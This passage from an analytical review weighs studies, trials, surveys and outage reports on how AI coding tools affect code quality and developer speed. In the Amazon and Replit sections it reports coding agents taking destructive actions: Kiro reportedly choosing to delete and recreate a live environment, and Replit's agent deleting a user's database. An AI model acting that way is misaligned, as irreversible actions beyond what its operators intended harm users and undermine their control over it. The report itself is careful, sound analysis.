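He and colleagues suspected that worse code was slowing the projects down. To test this, they modeled how a project's warnings and complexity in one month related to the lines of code it added in the next, for both adopters and non-adopters. A busy month can produce both more code and more warnings, so they used values from two and three months earlier to help isolate the effect of warnings and complexity on later output.

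They report that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines it adds by 64.5%, and that doubling its warnings cuts them by 50.3%. These figures seem to contain an arithmetic error. The model's coefficient for complexity is −0.718, so doubling complexity multiplies the lines added by 2^−0.718, or about 0.61, which is a 39% cut. The same calculation for warnings gives a 33% cut.

Even the original figures would not explain why the gain vanished. In the same models, Cursor multiplies the lines added by about 2.8. To cancel that, complexity would have to more than quadruple, or warnings would have to rise nearly sixfold. The observed increase in complexity would cut the lines added by only about 22% (1.416^−0.718 = 0.78), and the increase in warnings by only about 14% (1.303^−0.588 = 0.86).

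The researchers think many developers also tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it. Output remained higher than expected in months when someone was still editing a project's Cursor configuration. This fits their explanation but is weak support for it, because any month in which someone edits a configuration file has at least some activity.

### Projects that adopted coding agents

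Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, extended the analysis to agents such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. They dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent and included only projects with at least 10 such pull requests. Most of the projects adopted agents between April and July 2025, and the data run to November 2025.

They also divided the adopters by experience with AI. They found no trace of an AI code editor in 401 projects, while 117 had configuration files for Copilot, Cursor or Windsurf before adopting their first agent. The table compares both groups with the Cursor adopters. An asterisk marks results that chance could easily explain.

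| Change compared with matched projects | Cursor adopters | Agents as first AI tool | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6%* | +36.3% | +3.1%* |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0%* |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%* | +7.9%* | −0.9%* |

Agarwal and colleagues summarize the effects as about 18% more warnings and 39% higher complexity, the midpoints between their two groups. The estimate for warnings in the last column, marked with an asterisk, is almost the same as for newcomers, but it comes from far fewer projects, so its 95% range is wide, from about −5% to +49%. The asterisk therefore does not mean that experience with AI prevented warnings.

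The groups differed much more in speed. Projects new to AI added about 216% more lines than expected in the month they adopted agents, and roughly 49% to 109% more over the next six months. Projects that already had an AI editor got a brief boost, but by the sixth month they were adding about 61% fewer lines than expected. The editor may already have provided most of the available gain. These projects were also larger, with a median of 740 pull requests compared with 122, so their maintainers may have had less time to review what the agents produced.

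If complexity rose 43% in projects that were not adding more code, code volume cannot be the whole explanation. But complexity in this group was already significantly above the expected level two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused the whole increase. The earlier AI editors may have contributed, as the Cursor study would suggest, or the comparison projects may have been a poor match, since there were only 73 of them for the 117 adopters.

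Neither study found a clear rise in duplication, although GitClear found that copying had grown sharply. Some of this difference comes from how duplication is defined. The scanner used in both studies usually ignores repeated passages shorter than ten statements, while GitClear counts individual lines that appear more than once in a commit.

The two studies share three authors, a code scanner and a main statistical method, so they are not fully independent. Any bias in the method would affect both.

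### Written instructions for agents

An average increase in complexity may hide large differences between teams. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) went back to the projects that had adopted agents and checked whether each contained written instructions or settings for AI tools. A typical example is a text file of coding rules that an agent reads before it starts work. Of the 509 projects they could still trace, 273 had at least one such file in November 2025. Their main comparison covers only projects that had not used an AI editor before.

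| Change after adopting agents | No instructions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Complexity rose about half as much in projects with instructions, even though those projects added more code. The instructions may be the reason. A rule requiring an agent to run the code scanner before it finishes should reduce warnings almost by definition, but it might not prevent bugs that the scanner can't detect.

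The instructions may also be a sign of a careful team. Among all adopters, projects with instructions had a median of 389 pull requests, compared with 87 for the others, and about three times as many stars. Their maintainers may review code more strictly or pay for better models, which would improve quality with or without the instructions.

The timing makes it even harder to attribute the apparent benefit to the instruction files. In the main comparison, only 3.8% of the projects with instructions had any before the month they adopted agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that some teams probably wrote instructions because quality was already slipping, which would make the true benefit larger than it looks. But the comparison could also overstate the benefit, because projects that stayed healthy and active had more time and reason to add instructions before November 2025, while troubled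 ones may have been abandoned without any.

Chance could also explain the gap between the groups. Complexity rose significantly in each group, but this does not establish that the groups differ. A rough calculation from the reported standard errors, treating the two estimates as independent, suggests that a gap in complexity this large would appear about 18% of the time even if instructions made no difference. For warnings, the figure is about 40%.

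The new estimates also fit poorly with the earlier ones. Duplication rose by about 15% and 14% in the two groups, but Agarwal and colleagues had estimated a rise of only 8% for nearly the same projects combined. The combined estimate should normally fall between the estimates for the two groups.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rightly present their result as a hypothesis to test. A rules file takes little effort to write, so a team has good reason to try one without waiting for proof, but the file may not halve the damage. Complexity rose by more than a quarter even in the projects that had instructions.

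### Trials that assigned code or tools at random

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to work on. Between October 2024 and January 2025, developers submitted 76 valid solutions that added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. About half were written with AI. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to 75 new developers, who had to extend them without AI. Nearly all the participants were professionals.

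| Result for the second developer | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 developers in the second phase but got 75, so the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Their 95% range for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. About half of all participants took breaks, and many of them had to estimate their own working time.

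The researchers randomly assigned AI use in the second group of developers, which made those with and without AI comparable. In the first group, developers who preferred AI used it and the others worked without it. The AI users there included more Java beginners, which probably biased the comparison slightly against AI. The lead author works for CodeScene, which sells the quality score, but this gives him no obvious interest in either result.

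Developers made an overly complex function worse in 55% of the solutions that built on AI-assisted code, compared with 31% of the others, which fits the open-source studies. However, they also removed such functions more often when building on AI-assisted code, in 20% of cases compared with 9%, and the average scores ended up almost the same.

The field trials at Microsoft and Accenture were much larger but provide less evidence about quality. Both companies offered an early, code-completion version of Copilot to randomly chosen developers, and *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the results. Microsoft's trial ran from September 2022 to April 2023 with 1,746 developers, and Accenture's from July to December 2023 with 320. A third company took part but supplied no data on quality.

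Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, though reminders later raised this to 42.5%. The researchers therefore scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect on people who used Copilot because of the offer. For example, if an offer raises average output by 5% and the share of users by 20 percentage points, the estimated effect per user is 25%. This scaling also magnifies random noise.

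The trials measured quality mainly by build success, which is how often source code turns into a working program without an error. At Microsoft it fell by 1.3%, which could easily be due to chance. At Accenture it fell by 17.4%, or about nine percentage points from a starting rate of just over 50%, and a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. For the two companies combined, the fall was 5.5%, which could be due to chance.

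Accenture's developers had a lower build success rate, but they also ran 92% more builds. Cui and colleagues suggest that they may have been accepting suggestions and then building the program to test them. This could lower the success rate without making the finished code worse.

At Microsoft, reviewers became about 10% more likely to approve a change after its author began using Copilot, which is a mildly positive sign. But according to MIT Sloan, Demirer said his team never had access to the code and could not evaluate its quality. A trial registry entry with almost the same title as the study (Peng, 2024) lists build success as a primary outcome. Peng registered the trials in October 2024, long after they ended, so the entry does not show that the researchers chose this measure before seeing the results.

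Cui and colleagues also analyzed the same developers with difference-in-differences, as if Copilot had not been assigned at random. This is a rare check on the method used in the open-source studies.

| Effect of using Copilot | Difference-in-differences | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, Microsoft | +7.6% | +27.4% |
| Pull requests, Accenture | +52.7% | +17.9% |
| Build success, Microsoft | −0.7% | −1.3% |
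| Build success, Accenture | −20.7% | −17.4% |

For pull requests, difference-in-differences gave a much lower estimate than the trial at one company and a much higher one at the other. These gaps suggest that difference-in-differences can mislead in either direction, but they don't prove that either method is wrong, because the trial estimates are noisy and the two methods average over somewhat different developers. For build success, the methods agreed closely, which is mildly reassuring about using difference-in-differences to study quality.

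### Why the trials found less harm

The results differ partly because the open-source studies counted all the warnings and complexity in a project, while Borg and colleagues used an average score. One participant in their trial used AI to add 10,788 lines, mostly comments, test code and a large styling library, and earned the second-highest quality score of the first phase. Code like that can raise a project's average quality while giving its maintainers far more code to look after. If that is what happened, the results don't conflict, and both fit the view that AI mainly increases the amount of code.

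Borg and colleagues also excluded every solution that failed their acceptance tests, so code that plainly didn't work never reached the second developer. Hidden bugs would have affected the results only if they hindered that developer. The task took a few hours, so small complications had no time to build up as they can over months in a real project.

The studies also covered different tools. The Microsoft and Accenture trials tested code completion, Borg's participants mainly used Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and the projects in the second open-source study used agents. Later tools could be more harmful because people read less of the code, or less harmful because the models are better. Warnings increased less with agents than with Cursor, but the projects and months studied also differed, so this is not good evidence that later tools are less harmful.

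Companies may also handle AI-written code differently from small open-source projects. He and colleagues point out that a company can require reviews and tests that a small volunteer project may skip, and these could keep problems from accumulating. A company can also keep its developers using a tool that volunteers would have given up on, so any harm would have more time to build up.

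## METR's trials and the cost of checking AI output

DORA's 2025 report cited a trial in which developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran that trial in early 2025 and began a larger one that August. METR measured time in both trials and did not count defects. The results are still relevant to defects because developers have to spend time finding and removing faults in AI-written code before they merge it.

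### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large, popular open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, mostly in pieces of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task.

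Trials that count pull requests, like those at Microsoft and Accenture, can show an increase in output when developers have only split the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by having developers define their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so the result does not reflect a difference in skill between developers who like AI and those who don't.

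The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, mostly in February and March 2025. On the AI tasks they could use any tool, or none, and they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Each change went through the project's usual review. The measured time includes making any corrections the reviewer asked for, but not waiting for a review.

In simple averages, tasks took 34% longer when developers could use AI. But those tasks also looked slightly harder from the start, since developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for them without AI, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with the following model:

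log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F*

Here *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI, and *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. The estimated effect of AI on task time is e^β − 1, an increase of 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they believed it had saved 20%, but the measured effect was a 19% increase. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting an average saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

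Developers reported their own working times. For tasks with screen recordings, these reports showed a slowdown of 24%, close to the 25% measured from the recordings. Developers evidently knew how long a task had taken but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, which they never observed for the same task.

### How much AI output developers kept

Developers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated. When they rejected something, they either tried another prompt or gave up and reverted the edits. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the AI's work and wrote the solution by hand.

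All the developers said they had to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three-quarters said they read every line of it. In usable recordings of 44 tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up than they did when AI was not allowed.

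The researchers saw no difference in quality between pull requests made with AI allowed and those made without it, and every developer said they submitted only high-quality ones. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes per task on further changes when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it was not. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, reviewers may have found more to correct in the AI-assisted work, although the time also includes fixing conflicts with other people's changes.

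These results do not include a defect count. Becker and colleagues write that merged changes in these projects rarely contain mistakes, but they base this on the projects' strict standards and did not check whether bugs turned up later. With only 246 tasks, the trial was also too small to compare escaped defects.

### Did the extra time keep faults out?

The work had to meet the same standards with or without AI, so part of the slowdown could be time spent keeping faults out. An AI tool may write code with more faults than the developer would have, which a careful developer can fix by spending longer on the change. A team with weaker review might finish sooner and release the faults. This explanation would reconcile METR's result with the company data, in which developers merged more changes and teams had more bugs.

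The time records only partly support this. On a task that takes 119 minutes instead of 100, 9% of the time is about 11 minutes, or more than half of the extra 19. But developers also test and correct code they write themselves, so not all of those 11 minutes are extra. Some of the cleaning was also unrelated to faults. Developers complained about AI code that broke a project's style conventions or was needlessly complicated. When a developer reviews generated code and then discards it, trying the tool has added that review time, since the faults in that code would not have existed otherwise.

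The researchers examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown, or 21 in a later version of the paper, and found evidence for five. Of these, unreliable AI output best fits the idea that developers lost time maintaining quality. Two others have little to do with faults. The developers' optimism helps explain why they kept using a tool that slowed them down when they were free to stop. Their familiarity with the projects also mattered, because someone who already knows which line to change has little to gain from help.

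The other two causes, the size of the projects and the unwritten knowledge needed to work on them, partly concern defects. One developer explained that a particular line had to stay for an unusual case of backwards compatibility, meaning the software still had to work with something older, and that the AI model lacked this information. Deleting such a line could break the program for a few users even though every test passes. In a large, old project, a developer may need to know its history to spot the mistake.

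Becker and colleagues found less support for several other explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors under both conditions were still slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor probably didn't cause it. Prior experience with Cursor made no clear difference, though the one developer with more than 50 hours of it worked faster with AI. Developers wrote 47% more code for the same amount of forecast work when they could use AI, which might mean that they did more than the task required. But that difference could be due to chance, and AI slowed developers less if they thought it had expanded their tasks. The researchers call this evidence speculative because splitting 246 tasks into groups leaves few in each.

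One participant, who maintains a project of over a million lines that imitates a web browser, later wrote about his 19 tasks. When he had an agent write tests, it ignored conventions that were plain in neighboring files, and it sometimes tested an imagined problem instead of the bug a user had reported. Another time, a model kept adding a constant that does not exist in the web standard he was implementing, even after he objected. He had to check the output continually, which in cases like these kept real mistakes out of the project. But he also lost time to problems that didn't threaten the software's users, such as agents that got stuck on formatting warnings, could not find the right file or failed to put file names in alphabetical order.

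His account and the time records both suggest that keeping defects out of the code explains some of the slowdown, but probably not all of it. The researchers also had early evidence that agents working alone could often write the core of a solution while leaving out documentation and important tests. METR has since studied this gap in reviews of code that passes automated tests.

METR's developers had little reason to rush. METR paid them $150 an hour, partly because a bonus per task might have tempted them to lower their standards. Developers at a company may be under more time pressure. A manager who relied on the developers' forecasts would allow 76 minutes for a task that takes 119 with AI. If the deadline is firm, developers have to save 43 minutes, and reading generated code is easy to skip because nothing breaks immediately. METR did not test this, but overestimating AI's speed could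 lead to more defects this way.

### The follow-up trial

In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from its second trial, which covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. By then, more open-source developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

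| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Effect of AI on time per task | 19% more | 18% less | 4% less |
| Confidence interval | 2% more to 39% more | 38% less to 9% more | 15% less to 9% more |
| Hourly pay | $150 | $50 | $50 |

Both estimates from the second trial are compatible with no effect, but the change since the first trial is hard to explain by chance. If AI's effect had stayed the same, a gap as large as the one between the 19% increase and the 18% reduction would appear only about 2% of the time, assuming the two are independent estimates with 95% intervals. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, is therefore wrong to describe the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged." It went from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size, although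 the speedup is uncertain.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

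Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, while the other two take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 64%. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, the trial will show no saving.

Several other problems made the data worse. The lower pay probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long either task had taken. METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls its data "only very weak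 evidence" for the size of the improvement. It bases its belief in an improvement partly on conversations with participants, a kind of evidence that the first trial gave reason to doubt.

Some developers told METR that their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, for example in code quality or the number of tests. METR does not say whether the work was better with or without AI. The estimated time saving overstates the benefit of AI if developers accepted worse code to finish sooner, and understates it if they used AI to write tests they would otherwise have skipped.

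The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how much time checking takes now. It was measured with experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew very well. If checking takes less time now, the tools may write better code, developers may check it less, or both. The same explanations could apply to Faros's finding that developers went from accepting 20% of AI-generated code to accepting 60%. Either change could shorten a task by the same amount, but better code would reduce the number of faults that reach users, while less checking would increase it.

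### How much time people think AI saves

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers, conducted between February and April. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People can speed up a task without gaining much value from it. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't important to the project.

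Working three times as fast means spending 67% less time on a task. The 18% saving among returning developers in the second trial means working only about 1.2 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.82). Exaggeration may not explain the whole gap, because the trial probably understated the saving and the survey covered different people using newer tools. But METR looked closely at seven people who had put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. Two of them had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

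METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic, though METR acknowledges that they may also have overcorrected or been doing a different kind of work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was not representative.

Atlassian, which sells tools for planning and developing software, surveys developers every year about how much time AI saves them. In 2024, only 38% of developers said that AI saved them any time, according to Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*. In the next survey, of 3,500 developers and managers, 99% of developers reported saving time and 68% reported saving more than ten hours a week (Atlassian, 2025). In 2026, the share saving at least ten hours fell to 25%, according to Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in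 der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), or to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

The tools are unlikely to have become so much more useful in one year and so much less useful in the next. Atlassian's 2026 survey was much smaller than the previous year's, with just over 1,100 developers and about 400 managers, and its respondents may have differed. Developers may also have grown so used to AI that they can no longer judge well how long their work would take without it. METR's respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, a rise over roughly the same period in which Atlassian's survey found a fall.

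Both could be right if developers write code faster but lose the time elsewhere. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, 87% agreed that AI helped them write and release code faster, but 65% reported extra work reviewing AI-generated code. Inside IT also writes that 72% had more friction in their work than before AI, but it may have misread the survey. InfoQ reports that 28% had noticeably less friction, so the 72% is probably everyone else, including people who noticed no change.

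InfoQ adds that engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. If so, asking only the person who wrote a change will miss some of the time spent checking it. METR's first trial has the same gap, because it included the time authors spent on corrections after a review but not the time reviewers spent reading.

### Do developers misjudge quality too?

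METR's first trial shows that experienced developers can misjudge whether AI makes them faster, even after many hours of using it. This doesn't mean they also misjudge whether the code is good. The developers in the trial rejected more than half of what Cursor generated and rewrote much of the rest, so they did notice faults in it. They also knew the code they were working on well, and had reviewers who would tell them if they had missed something.

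Still, there are reasons to expect similar mistakes about quality. Some developers in the trial said that working with AI took less effort, and one said he "didn't really think about some of the problems." Less effort can make a task seem shorter, and it might also make the result seem sounder than it is, because developers don't worry about difficult cases they haven't thought about. Polish can also mislead people. *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* (Sands, 2026) reports that reviewers were 22% less likely to catch flaws in drafts that AI had polished. Unlike a draft, code can be run, but a reviewer who reads neat, well-commented code could easily make the same mistake.

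Developers get feedback on quality more slowly than on speed. The developers METR studied knew when they had finished a task and still misjudged how AI had affected their speed. A developer may not learn for months that a defect reached production, and may never learn of it if someone else fixes it. The combination of better code ratings and less stable releases in DORA's surveys is consistent with misplaced confidence in code quality, though larger releases could also explain it.

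Developers in METR's trial had some sense of where AI would help, even though they were too optimistic overall. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest time savings. The same could be true of quality. A developer might correctly pick out the riskiest of ten AI-assisted changes while underestimating the risk in all ten. That judgment would be useful for deciding what to review first, but not for deciding whether AI has raised the defect rate.

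Researchers could test this by adding one question to a trial like METR's. Before merging each change, the developer would estimate the chance that it contains a fault, and the researchers would later trace bug reports to the changes that caused them. If developers gave AI-assisted changes a 5% chance of being faulty but 10% turned out to be, while their estimates for other changes were accurate, they would be misjudging quality as they misjudged speed. The trial would need thousands of changes and many months of use, and researchers would have to find developers still willing to do half of their work without AI.

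## Production failures linked to AI-assisted work

Engineers usually reconstruct a serious outage step by step, and their account can show how a particular fault got past a company's checks, which surveys and averages cannot. Amazon and Spotify have published accounts of failures from 2025 and 2026, when their developers were adopting AI tools. News reports blamed AI for several of Amazon's failures, but Amazon disputes much of that reporting.

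### What it takes to blame AI-written code

People need to know what caused a failure before they can blame AI-written code, but companies often give only a vague cause. When Amazon's shopping site went down in March 2026, the company first attributed the outage to "a software code deployment," according to Rogelberg's *Proceed with caution* (2026). That description points to a new release but doesn't identify the fault or who or what wrote the code.

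Linking a production failure to AI-assisted work requires a record of who or what wrote the faulty lines. Anthropic's *Q&A* with Spotify describes 73% of Spotify's pull requests as "AI-authored." That label doesn't show whether a developer rewrote half of the agent's draft, or whether a person typed the line that later failed. The record also has to last, because a fault can sit in a program for years before anything triggers it.

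Finally, they need a comparison with other code. If AI writes 73% of changes and every change is equally risky, about 73 of every 100 failures caused by changes will involve AI. A list of those 73 failures would look alarming but would say nothing against AI. If AI-authored changes caused 85 of the 100 instead, they would be failing about twice as often as the others:

(85 ÷ 73) ÷ (15 ÷ 27) = 2.1

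An AI tool can also contribute to a failure without writing any code, by running a destructive command or giving an engineer bad advice.

### Spotify's account

Singer published his account of Spotify's quality problems on September 16, 2026. By then, the company's developers were merging more than twice as many changes a month as before. One of its chief executives had said in February that its best developers had not written a line of code since December (Fortune, 2026). Singer describes problems with processing uploads, automated updates, computing capacity and the mobile app, and says "AI slop" was not among the causes.

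The failure most relevant to escaped defects came from an automated update. Spotify runs nearly 3,000 services, and its Fleet Management system makes routine changes to them every day. Most of these changes merge automatically once they pass the checks. For over a year, the system has also used a coding agent called Honk for harder jobs, such as a recent three-day move to a new version of Java. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* explains that Honk verifies its work by building the software on several operating systems. A successful build shows that the parts fit together, but not that they will behave properly under real traffic.

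This year, an automated upgrade of a dependency (outside code that a program relies on) passed Spotify's checks, then failed in production and affected users. Singer does not say whether an agent made the upgrade. Fleet Management automated changes for years before it used agents, and the fault may have been in the dependency itself. The case is therefore poor evidence about AI, though it is good evidence that Spotify's checks missed something. Spotify is strengthening its safeguards, expanding its ability to undo releases, and scheduling automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns each service. The new schedule won't make upgrades less likely to fail, but someone who knows the service will be at work when one does.

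On June 24, several small problems combined to delay new video podcasts on Spotify by hours. A scheduled batch of background work was competing with new episodes for computing power. A recent quality improvement had increased the processing each episode needed, and a scheduling bug had cut the system's output by about 10%. A loss that small can create a backlog when a system is nearly full. For example, a system that can process 100 episodes an hour keeps up when 95 arrive, but if its capacity drops to 90, the queue grows by five episodes every hour. Spotify's alerts also had gaps, so valid episodes could wait in a queue unnoticed.

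Singer calls these causes "garden variety" and says they were Spotify's own. He doesn't say whether a person or an AI tool wrote the faulty code, and either can introduce an ordinary bug.

Demand for AI has contributed to another group of failures by making computing capacity scarce across the industry. When Spotify moved traffic away from a failed region earlier this year, the other regions had less spare capacity to absorb it, and users noticed problems that would once have been trivial. Incident counts like those from Faros would include such failures, which could become more common as AI spreads even if AI tools wrote no faulty code.

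The mobile app's small regressions could add up unnoticed. Suppose each release takes 0.5% longer to start than the last, and the company blocks only releases that take more than 2% longer. Every release would pass, but after 40 releases the app would take 22% longer to start (1.005⁴⁰ ≈ 1.22). A team that merges twice as many changes could reach that point in half the time, even if each change did no more harm. Comparing each release with one from a year earlier would reveal the slowdown.

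All this supports Singer's view that Spotify's systems for maintaining quality had not kept up with its pace of change. It does not test his claim that AI-assisted code is not inherently worse, because he gives no failure rates for changes made with and without AI. He also has a reputation to protect. Three weeks later, he announced a venture called Spotify Technology with the slogan "Proven at Spotify, now yours," according to Spotify's engineering blog.

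### Amazon's disputed cases

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported, and repeated in its later article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make certain changes. Kiro then chose to "delete and recreate the environment." The newspaper's sources were four Amazon employees, according to The Stack.

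Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls," not AI. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless users configure it otherwise, and that the engineer's account had broader permissions than expected.

These accounts are compatible because the permissions made the deletion possible and, if the employees are right, Kiro initiated it. Amazon called the involvement of AI a "coincidence," since someone working by hand could have done the same. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made this error but did not. Settling the argument would require knowing how often engineers with the same permissions delete a live environment, and nobody has published that. Tests of the code would not have caught the reported failure,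 because it was a bad action rather than a defect in code. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production, which should help prevent rash actions by both people and agents.

In a similar but less disputed case, the coding platform Replit acknowledged in 2025 that its agent had deleted data from a user's application database, as Hall recounts in *AI code quality* (2026). Replit had not sufficiently separated development data from live data. It restored the lost data and now separates the two by default.

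Amazon's retail business had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). In one, which lasted nearly six hours, shoppers could not check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector. A briefing note for a meeting about the outages, obtained by the Financial Times, described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors. Roytburg reports that the reference to AI was gone from the document by the time of the meeting.

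On March 11, Amazon responded that only one of the incidents discussed had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

Amazon's reply and the deleted passage could both be accurate, because the reply covers outages from a single week, while the passage, as Roytburg describes it, concerned a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon goes too far when it calls the cause of the wiki incident "unrelated to AI," since its own account includes bad advice from an AI tool. But an engineer who read the same outdated page might have made the same mistake, and Amazon says its systems then let the error spread further than they should have.

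According to the Financial Times, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who called the meeting, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers now needed senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement.

Job cuts are another possible cause. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that layoffs had left their units with more urgent incidents every day. Amazon also disputes this. If a company cuts staff while it adopts AI, a rise in outages could come from the cuts, from the AI tools, or from having fewer people to check more changes.

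### The AWS disruption of October 2025

Some people also blamed AI for a much larger failure, which disrupted AWS for more than 14 hours on October 19 and 20, 2025, and took down apps such as Snapchat and Fortnite. 80 Level's *Amazon Allegedly Replaced 40% of AWS DevOps Workers With AI* repeated a rumor about layoffs but stated that it was not claiming a connection to the outage. Landymore, in *AWS Outage That Took Down Internet*, suggested that if Amazon was relying on AI to fill the gaps, the outage could be "a stunning example" of replacing employees with AI and having it backfire.

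The published cause is much more specific. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes happen to act in an unlucky order. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into numerical network addresses. One AWS program writes plans for which addresses to use, and three copies of another program, called Enactors, apply them. The failure went as follows:

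1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then fell far behind in applying it.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address.

The automation could not fix the empty record, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team later said that a test could run a million times without producing this sequence, according to an automatic transcript in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The original design was correct, but the code had drifted from it in small details over the years. Howard's team used an AI assistant, Amazon Q, to compare the production code with a mathematical model of the design, and it helped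 them find the differences that mattered.

Hall contrasts this defect with AI-written code, but AWS has not established that a person wrote the defective code. Neither AWS's summary nor Howard's talk identifies who or what wrote it, though nothing in either points to AI. The layoffs would at most help explain a slow recovery. The failure also shows that code can pass all its tests and still bring down much of the internet without any known use of an AI tool.

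### Why the cases give no rate

An average such as Faros's can show that incidents became more common, but not what would have prevented them. Remedies differ by case. Narrower permissions would probably have stopped Kiro, but would not have corrected an outdated wiki. A single well-documented case establishes that a particular kind of failure can happen, and a company can act on that without knowing how common the failure is.

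Counting such cases is much harder, partly because it is unclear which failures should count. None of the Amazon or Spotify failures is a confirmed case of faulty AI-written code. A broader definition that covers failures in which an AI tool acted or gave advice would include the Cost Explorer, wiki and Replit incidents. Including everything AI contributed to would add Spotify's capacity shortages.

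Public lists of incidents include disputed claims, so adding up their entries would count those claims as facts. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and uses AI to write the summaries. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) records at least two outages, but Amazon admits to only one. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes failures in both Amazon's store and AWS to poorly reviewed AI-generated code, but Amazon denies that this was the cause.

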